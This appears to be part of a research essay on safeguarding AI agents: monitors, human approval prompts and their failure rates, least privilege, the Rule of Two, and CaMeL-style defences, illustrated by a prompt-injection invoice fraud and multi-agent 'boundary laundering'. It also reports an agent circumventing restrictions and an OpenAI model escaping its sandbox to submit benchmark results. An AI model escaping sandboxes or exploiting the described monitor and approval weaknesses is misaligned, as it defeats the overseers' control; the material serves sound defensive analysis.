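OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. If the monitor finds a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI then reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It published no miss rate or false-alarm rate.

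A monitor of this kind could detect that the assistant opened message 17, changed a supplier's bank details, and then paid the new account, even though each step might pass by itself. But to follow the sequence, the monitor has to read far more of the record, including text that strangers wrote, so it is more exposed to the dilemma than a classifier that receives only tool calls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a larger monitoring system that the company introduced for its own training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. Detectors that need little computing power examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence. The most serious alerts go straight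 to staff on call. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects a problem. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour would be a large improvement for a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal, which nobody had noticed for 54 days. But the invoice run took less than five minutes, so it could have finished before an alert went out.

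## Approval: asking a person before each action

An approval prompt can stop payments that an alert arriving after a five-minute run can't, because the harness holds each proposed action until a person allows or refuses it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined, all in real use as of April 2026, asked for approval during a run. Premise 5 is that approving individual actions does not make up for what reports, logs and monitors miss.

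### Informed approval

A click on "allow" is only useful as a check if the person could have judged the action. Approval is informed if the approver:

1. knows what will happen if the action goes ahead,
2. knows why the agent is proposing it, and
3. has the attention to refuse.

Programmers often have to approve commands without knowing what they will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run, which could read a password or delete a folder.

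Payments are easier to understand. Suppose the fraudster's imitation email names an Irish supplier, and the harness asks the bookkeeper, "Pay 4,800 euros to this account?" The bookkeeper knows what will happen, and a genuine invoice for 4,800 euros is due this week. But the bookkeeper does not know that the account number came from message 17 and not from the invoice, so the request looks like any other.

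If the harness asked the assistant to add a reason, the assistant would write that the supplier has changed banks, because it has accepted the forged email as fact. An explanation from the agent can therefore make a bad payment look better. The bookkeeper needs facts from a source the fraudster could not influence, such as that the account first appeared on Tuesday in a message from an unknown address, and that the last 14 payments to this supplier went to a different account. Most bookkeepers who read that would phone the supplier.

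Sometimes the evidence needed to judge a request is spread over several earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

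### Anthropic's comparison of people and a classifier

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The company published this figure in August 2026 to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team accounts, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

The 97% does not show this by itself, because a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all prompts if nearly all of them were for harmless commands. How often people refuse a dangerous command is more important, and Anthropic commissioned an experiment to find out.

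A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was evaluating. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

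The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. Both stopped another 137. Adding the testers as a second check would have stopped only those six extra commands, bringing the total to 943, or 89.6%.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to examine prompts less carefully as they accumulate. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain these approvals, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If those figures apply elsewhere, reducing the number of prompts alone would probably not lead people to catch much more than 17% of dangerous commands.

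By the informativeness principle, an approval is evidence of safety only if people approve dangerous actions less often than harmless ones. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of requests, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. If they refuse 13.6% of dangerous ones, then

$$\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{harmless})}\approx\frac{0.864}{0.97}\approx 0.89$$

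A rare danger is therefore only about 11% less likely among approved actions than among all proposed actions. With the 5% refusal rate late in a session, the reduction is about 2%. These estimates are rough because they combine data from real users and paid testers.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Having no files of their own to lose may have made the testers careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic's announcement gives no examples of the dangerous commands. It also omits how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier stopped, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. But the classifier's false-alarm rate was low in Anthropic's earlier tests, and a difference of 800 to six is too large to dismiss. It is less certain that bookkeepers would do as badly with payments as these testers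 did with commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

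### When people turn the prompts off

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts, so they may never see a request they should refuse. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to act without asking, which programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the agent asked for approval, but the user could not tell from the prompt what the command would do. Some reports involved both problems.

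These numbers do not show how often approval fails. Most of the reports came from GitHub, where people report software faults, not the times they read a prompt and clicked "deny". Of the 290 reports, 83 described a weakness without showing any harm, and only 21 involved prompt injection. Faults in the harness contributed to 218 cases and mistakes by the model to 168, so failures in user review were the least common of the three causes.

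The reports suggest that bad prompts and missing prompts are connected. Zhong and colleagues argue that people enable YOLO mode, which lets the agent act without asking, because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session, many of them hard to understand. The damage can be permanent. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases with demonstrated harm or a working attack involved data the user could not fully recover or a secret that had already leaked.

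### Automation bias and the loss of skill

A break can relieve the fatigue of approving requests, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents also does lasting harm by eroding the skills that the overseer needs.

Their argument extends the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. But the operator still has to step in when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the rare and difficult cases that require the most skill.

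A bookkeeper who enters every payment by hand learns which suppliers bill monthly, roughly how much they charge, and perhaps which banks they use. This knowledge makes a strange request stand out. After two years of approving the assistant's payments instead, the bookkeeper may have forgotten much of it, and a new colleague may never have learned it. The firm would still have a person approving each payment, but that person would be worse at spotting fraud.

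Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes this worse. A run of correct suggestions encourages it, and so do approval prompts, which present the agent's choice first and leave it to the person to object. Mitchell and colleagues also mention anchoring, in which people who see a system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

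Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward confident, oversimplified summaries, which would make careful review harder still. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from developers' accounts of their own work. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study does not support the claim about lost skill either, because it happened within single sessions. Critics might reply that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to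 authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task. The argument about lost skill seems strongest for jobs that a firm hands over completely, since a bookkeeper who still pays some invoices by hand would probably keep most of the skill.

### The case for approval

The best argument for keeping a person involved, given by Wang, Li and Tian, is that only the person knows what they want. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves a lot unsaid, and a better model cannot recover information missing from its input. The bookkeeper may know that a supplier's owner mentioned a new bank on the phone last week, or that the firm is disputing an invoice and does not want to pay it yet. No general rule would cover either case, and the assistant would have no way to know about the call or the dispute.

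Text planted to hijack the assistant might also hijack an automated monitor, but a person has different weaknesses. A bookkeeper can fall for a fraudster's story but will not follow instructions hidden in white text on a white background.

Approval also assigns responsibility. If a firm records who approved a payment and what facts that person saw, it can find out what went wrong, and the person has a reason to be careful. Holding them responsible is fair only if the approval was informed. When a bookkeeper has to click through 58 requests per run, approval mainly gives the firm someone to blame, because the bookkeeper is unlikely to have examined each request.

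Wang, Li and Tian also treat the popularity of approval as evidence that it works, since companies and open-source communities had built the 21 systems independently and all of the systems kept people involved in security. This evidence is weak because approval prompts are easy to build and move part of the blame from developer to user, so developers might use them even if they did little good. The argument was also soon out of date. In April, Wang, Li and Tian wrote that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. By August, Anthropic had made a classifier the default reviewer, with a person as the fallback after repeated refusals.

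Anthropic's experiment is evidence against the idea that people catch what machines miss. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers refused six of those (5%). They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so they were, if anything, worse at the cases where the classifier needed help. But the experiment did not test approval where it should be most valuable, in cases that depend on private knowledge of what a user wants, because these commands were dangerous to almost anyone.

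### Better prompts: studies with people

People may oversee agents better when approval prompts are few, cover whole plans, or state the consequences of an action. The evidence is strongest for stating consequences.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests. Each made 12 decisions using one of four displays, and half of the requests broke the user's rules. The first display gave a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment contained material from the full invoice records.

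| Study and display | Prohibited, unrequested or dangerous actions | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, command prompts during a coding job | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact details | 6 of 12 | 56.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, restriction and full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequences | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
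| Yan, plain description of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequences may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Each display had only 20 reviewers, and the analysis was exploratory. Reviewers with the best display also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than those with the short description (85.8% compared with 91.7%).

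Better decisions took longer, with a median time of 33 seconds when the consequences were stated and 16 seconds with the short description. At 33 seconds each, the bookkeeper would need less than three minutes to review the five payments in the invoice run, but about 32 minutes to review all 58 tool calls.

The refusal rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the tasks differed. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge requests, half of which were bad. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding job and saw one bad request among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real use. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who rarely see a violation may behave differently.

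In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cutting the approval prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably better at refusing actions the user had not requested. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action. A second group was asked only about the 10 actions that a model had not cleared, which included all seven unrequested ones. The second group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for the first.

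A third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: always allow, always ask or never allow. These participants received about 11 prompts on average but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "always ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment ended, so the comparison with the other groups is not fully randomized.

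An 18-action session is too short to test what happens after hundreds of prompts. Some of the "failures" are also debatable. When every action needed approval, 88% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but many of them may have liked the idea, and users are entitled to approve things they didn't originally request. But participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so feeling in control is not a good measure of protection.

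Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. However, they may reject plans because they want a different design, not because they have spotted a danger. A plan also has to come at the right time to reveal a prompt injection. If the office assistant presents its plan before opening the inbox, the plan will be harmless because the assistant has not yet read message 17. If it presents a plan just before paying, that plan might include the line "update the supplier's bank details", which the bookkeeper could question.

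More information can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions. A redesigned display increased their confidence, especially when they were wrong, and the researchers suspect that its green check marks contributed. Even an active reviewer can miss a problem by checking the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on all tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

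Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, as Anthropic's vendor did, to see whether the reviewer catches them. A firm could occasionally insert a fake request to pay an unknown account and record what the bookkeeper does. It could respond to missed errors with a break, more training or a change of reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, and making different people responsible for approving work and for meeting its deadline. These proposals draw on research into people and automation, but their effect on the approval of AI agents' actions still needs testing.

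### Better prompts: simulations and software tests

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when the system that decides which actions need approval also tires the reviewer. The simulated reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\ell-C)\big)$$

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. Up to that point, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further review reduces the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

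In this model, asking for approval more often can make the agent less safe. Turan applied it to 125 actions, most of them dangerous or ambiguous. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to check everything, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores.

In this model, a fraudster could also attack approval by first getting the agent to propose many harmless actions and hiding the dangerous one near the end. With 50 harmless actions, the attack had a 40% chance of success when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, but it failed when the system sent only 26%.

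Turan states that these results follow from the assumption about fatigue and are not findings about real people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect seems especially optimistic given Anthropic's 17% figure. If people miss most dangers from the start, sending them fewer requests will help less than it does in the simulation.

Zhong and colleagues propose replacing many small approvals with one review at the end. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes to files separate until the user accepts them, and asks before the agent reads sensitive files. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision, so a user could have rejected them, though the test doesn't show whether one would have. The design also depends on being able to undo actions, so it suits document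 edits better than emails or bank transfers, which need approval before they happen.

A display that states an action's consequences depends on software to work them out correctly. In Hossain and colleagues' study with people, the stated consequences were always correct. In a separate software test, their monitor identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it could not judge the other six. It did worse when parts of the agent's record were missing. A reviewer who has learned to trust such a display may be less careful when it shows no warning.

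### What approval adds to the invoice run

With five requests a week, the bookkeeper could give informed approval. Each request would show the supplier, the amount, the account, where the account number came from, and where earlier payments had gone. The harness would take these facts from its own records rather than from the assistant's explanation. The review would take a few minutes, and the bookkeeper would see the fraudster's false bank details and could phone the supplier to check them.

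Even so, approval would probably not secure the assistant by itself. With Hossain and colleagues' best display, reviewers let through 24.2% of bad requests. At that rate, if the fraudster gets three requests as far as the prompt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.758³, or about 56%. This assumes the three decisions are independent, but a bookkeeper who refused the first request might well become suspicious and refuse the rest.

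Approval is more useful as one of several safeguards than on its own. Suppose an attacker has a 2.0% chance of getting an assistant to propose a bad payment, as in the best prompt injection results for Claude Opus 5, and the bookkeeper approves 24.2% of such requests. The attacker's overall chance falls to about 0.5%, so about five of every 1,000 targeted firms would lose money instead of 20.

So premise 5 holds for approval as people mostly use it today, with frequent requests that contain little evidence. It is weaker for a few important actions whose consequences the approver can check. Software engineers may find it hard to reduce a coding agent's work to five such decisions, since any of hundreds of commands could contain a harmful change. The five payment requests work only because somebody already configured the harness to hold payments and let the other 53 tool calls through.

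### Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people responsible for it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally,
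- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the system's output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system, and
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are close to the conditions for informed approval, since an overseer needs to understand the system and be free to refuse. But for most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, it generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

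Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not the office assistant. It applies from the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the Act's rules on logs.

Mitchell and colleagues criticize rules of this kind for describing what overseers must be able to do without addressing whether people can realistically do it. This criticism of the duty on automation bias is fair, because a recruiter with 300 applications to get through can know about the bias and still accept a ranking. Reversal also has limits, since a person can overrule a ranking but cannot recall a confidential file that an agent has already sent.

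The Act's requirement that oversight be effective is stronger than a list of required features. A provider that offered only a stop button and a stream of vague prompts might not meet it. But the Act sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, so a regulator would have to judge effectiveness case by case. A provider could support a claim that its oversight is effective by planting known problems, such as a CV that contains hidden instructions, and measuring how often recruiters notice them.

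## Limits set in advance: restricting what the agent can do

A list of approved payees would stop the transfer to the account ending 4471 even if nobody had noticed anything wrong with message 17. The bank would refuse to pay any account that wasn't on the list, whether or not the assistant had been hijacked. A monitor or an approver has to judge whether something is wrong with a particular action. A limit doesn't depend on that judgment, so it still works when the overseer can't tell whether anything is wrong.

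Suppose an attacker makes *n* independent attempts in a week, each with probability *p* of hijacking the agent, and *H* is the largest total loss that the agent's permitted actions could cause in that week. Then

$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;\big(1-(1-p)^n\big)\,H\;\le\;H$$

Better training reduces *p*, but a persistent attacker can respond by increasing *n*. *H* does not depend on either. If the firm lets the assistant pay anyone but caps payments at £10,000 a week, a fraudster could take up to that amount each week until somebody checked the bank statement. If the assistant can pay only approved payees, a fraudster who isn't on the list can't receive a payment.

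The argument against relying on watching concludes in favour of limits like these, and that conclusion needs testing as much as the premises do.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their principles for protecting computer systems in 1975. For the office assistant, it might look like this:

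| Access | Convenient to grant | Enough for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read, send and delete | Read this week's messages |
| Web | Any address | Pages on suppliers' own domains |
| Payments | Any account, any amount | Listed accounts, up to £5,000 each and £10,000 a week |
| Supplier list | Read and edit | Read |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the assistant could edit the supplier list, the fraudster's message could lead it to change the supplier's bank details before paying, and the payment would pass the check.

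Where the firm sets a limit also matters. If the bookkeeper types a £5,000 limit into the task, compaction can remove it, and a hijacked assistant may ignore it even if it remains. Setting the same limit in the bank's settings avoids both problems.

David C cites a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A stranger who emails the firm has no right to make payments, so an assistant reading that email wouldn't either. The firm would then need to separate the part of the system that reads emails from the part that makes payments.

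For coding agents, the usual limit is a sandbox, which restricts the files, programs and network connections that the agent's commands can reach. The security company Sophos notes that this protection is often optional. The agent OpenClaw, for instance, can run its tool calls in separate containers, but only if the user turns the feature on. Its documentation also warns that this is "not a perfect security boundary". Another tool, nono, has the operating system block access to sensitive files from the moment the agent starts, and the model cannot override the block.

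A sandbox would do little to protect the invoice run, because the payment tool is designed to act outside it. Capable models may also look for unintended ways out. One OpenAI model spent an hour getting out of its sandbox to submit benchmark results.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some kinds of access are much more dangerous together than separately. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows them sends the private data to the attacker. Copilot had all three properties when researchers demonstrated EchoLeak. If any one of them is missing, the theft fails even if the model follows every instruction in the attacker's email.

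The outward channel is the hardest to recognise. Any web request, even one that loads an image, can carry stolen data in its address, and so can a link that the user clicks. According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed reported leaks by closing the channel the researchers used. They can't do this for users who connect their own tools, since one tool may supply the private data and another the way out. Willison's example of a single tool with all three properties is GitHub's connector for AI agents, which could read public comments that anyone can write, open private code, and publish proposed changes.

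The trifecta describes data theft, and the invoice fraud doesn't require any data to leave the firm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. It states that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs,
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data,
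- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The office assistant has all three, and the firm could remove any of them:

| Removed | The assistant after the change | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads only messages from senders the firm trusts | Invoices from new suppliers, and most web pages |
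| B | Works from a separate invoice mailbox, with no access to the bank | Payment by the assistant |
| C | Pays only listed accounts, or others after approval | Automatic payment to new or changed accounts |

The third option shows that the rule is less exact than a count of properties suggests. The assistant can still move money, but Meta would treat property C as controlled because the recipients are trusted. Similarly, the travel assistant in Meta's example can still make bookings after the user confirms them, and it can open web addresses from trusted sources but not ones it composed itself. The safety of such an agent depends on how well these restrictions are written and, where the rule relies on approval, on whether the user reads the request. Meta acknowledges that a user might confirm a warning blindly.

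Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, but this doesn't keep out untrusted text if the agent has memory. A note saved from the fraudster's message in March would bring untrusted text into an April session that is counted as having none.

### CaMeL and the invoice run

CaMeL is a more systematic way to separate reading from acting. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) how CaMeL extends his 2023 proposal, which used one language model to plan and another to read.

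In the invoice run, leaving out the web pages, CaMeL would work like this:

1. The planner, a language model, receives the bookkeeper's request and descriptions of the tools. It never receives the text of any message. From the request alone, it writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the 40 messages.
3. The program passes each message to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model returns values in a fixed format, such as a supplier's name, an amount, a due date and an account number.
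4. The interpreter labels every value with its source.
5. Before each payment, the interpreter applies a policy, a function that receives the proposed action, its details and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

In simplified form, the planner's program might be:

```
for message in get_messages("this week"):
    invoice = extract(message, "supplier, amount, due date, account")
    if invoice.due_this_week:
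        pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The labels follow the data through the program. If the interpreter computes a value *z* from *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, and *L* is the set of sources attached to a value, then

$$L(z)=L(x_1)\cup\dots\cup L(x_k)$$

A total computed from messages 17 and 23 therefore carries both labels. This kind of tracking is called information-flow control. Taint tracking is a simpler form with only one label, "tainted", for anything from an untrusted source.

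Suppose message 17 contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. The quarantined model, not the planner, reads the message. It may obey the instruction, but it has no tool for sending email. The program has no line that sends email either, so the attack fails however well the fraudster words it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on trusted information.

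The false bank details are harder to stop. The program does contain a line that pays invoices, and the quarantined model may return the account ending 4471 as the supplier's. Willison's 2023 design had this weakness, which CaMeL addresses with labels and policies. But a policy that blocked every account number found in an email would block all five payments, because the genuine invoices also came by email.

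Two other policies would work better. One compares the account with the supplier list, which is an ordinary payee list and doesn't need CaMeL. The other uses the labels to accept an account number only if it comes from a message sent from the supplier's recorded address. This would catch the imitation email because the interpreter can take the sender from the mail server's record, even if the quarantined model misidentified the sender. For this one payment, CaMeL adds only a little protection beyond a payee list, but it adds much more against the other things a fraudster might tell the assistant to do.

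### What CaMeL costs, and its successors

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites the original results, in which the agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

A loss of seven percentage points is modest, but newer tests have found larger losses. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran five models on AssetOpsBench, in which several agents share tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to settle on a program before anyone knew what the data would contain.

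The same researchers found a security gap when several CaMeL agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asked a main agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One subagent fetched the data from a database where the attacker had planted an instruction. The main agent pasted the summary into its request to a second subagent, which sent it to the colleague. But the second subagent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and also added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that any such group of agents with a tool that returns untrusted data will be exposed to it by at least one user request.

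One remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends to another into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and data values, which it does not. The interpreter blocks the request if any tool output has entered the instruction.

They tested the three arrangements on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks per model in each:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
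|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for most of the average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this test adding CaMeL would have brought the drawbacks without any measurable benefit. But the attacks came from a fixed collection, and attack success rates that were low on such collections have often risen sharply when attackers adapted. CaMeL's protection against changes to the agent's plan doesn't depend on the attacker's wording, so it should hold up better.

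This approach depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly, and the current interpreter has a known gap. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a message says so. If no message does, the value stays "no" and keeps its trusted label, even though it now depends on what the messages said. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this fault. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of information flow in agents, points to a more general weakness: designers often relax a system's guarantee on purpose to keep the system usable. Reviewers should therefore examine those exceptions most closely.

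Setting limits in advance reduces performance much more for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that an adapted version kept at most 57% of the performance of larger commercial models on OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks. The planner has to prepare for screens it hasn't seen, so its plans need roughly ten times as many steps and branches as on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never runs. Attackers can also exploit the branches, which the researchers call branch steering. For example, a fake button can send the agent down a planned path that the user would not have wanted in that situation.

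### AgentSys: keeping strangers' text out of the main agent's window

AgentSys also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, but it lets that model change its plan. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a planted instruction stays in an ordinary agent's context window for the rest of the run. In four-step AgentDojo tasks, attacks planted in the first tool result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the second result and 5.9% for the third. These groups may differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with early instructions having more chances to work.

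In AgentSys, the main agent gives each tool call to a worker with its own context window. The worker reads the result and returns only the values the main agent requested, in a format that ordinary code checks. If the format requires an amount and an account number, a worker that has read the fraudster's message cannot return a paragraph of instructions. The main agent then uses those values to choose its next step, whereas CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program first.

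Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2.19% of the time with isolation alone and 0.78% of the time against the full system, which adds checks by a validator and a filter. The agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 63.5% without it, so Wen and colleagues found no loss of usefulness. On ASB, another benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.25% of the time.

AgentSys offers a weaker guarantee than CaMeL. A false account number in the right format would pass the format check, and the main agent would receive it without a label showing that it came from a stranger. When a task needs free text, such as a contract summary, the format has to allow sentences, which can contain instructions.

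### Fixed policies, approval and taint tracking compared

Aljumaily and colleagues tested several kinds of defence against the same attacks. They built 13 tasks and 12 tools, including tools for email, files and industrial controls. The tools and policies ran as real code, but most experiments replaced the language model with one formula and the human reviewer with another. Each harmful action had a severity from 0 to 10, and they counted 8 or above as severe.

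Their strictest policy gives the agent only the permissions that the user's request implies and forbids it from sending out confidential data. Their form of taint tracking marks the whole session once the agent has read untrusted content. In a marked session, even fairly minor changes, such as writing a file, need a person's approval. In the invoice run, the first message from a stranger would mark the session, and all five payments would need approval.

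The simulated reviewer catches a bad request with probability

$$h=0.9\times\max(0.3,\;1-0.3L)\times 0.93^{k}$$

where *L* is the average number of harmless requests per task and *k* counts earlier attempts and requests by the attacker. With no harmless requests, the reviewer catches 90% of bad requests at first, but only about 44% after 10 earlier ones.

The worst case is an agent that always obeys the attacker and keeps trying different actions:

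| Defence | Runs with a severe action | Average harm | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.00 | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 62% | 7.08 | 98% |
| Approval and taint tracking, no fixed policy | 100% | 10.00 | 99% |
| Strictest policy | 0% | 0.69 | 98% |
| Strictest policy, approval and taint tracking | 0% | 0.26 | 97% |

Without a fixed policy, approval was no better than no defence, because the agent kept asking until the reviewer made a mistake. The reviewer's fatigue was only a small part of the problem, since severe actions still occurred in 92.6% of runs when fatigue and the effect of repeated requests were removed. A reviewer who independently catches 90% of bad requests has about a 93% chance of approving at least one of 25.

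An approval cap limits this by automatically refusing any further requests after a set number in one run:

| Requests allowed | Severe actions, approval without a fixed policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Average harm, approval with the strictest policy | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% | 0.04 | 96.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% | 0.22 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 0.24 | 96.9% |
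| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% | 0.24 | 96.9% |
| No cap | 100% | 99.5% | 0.24 | 96.9% |

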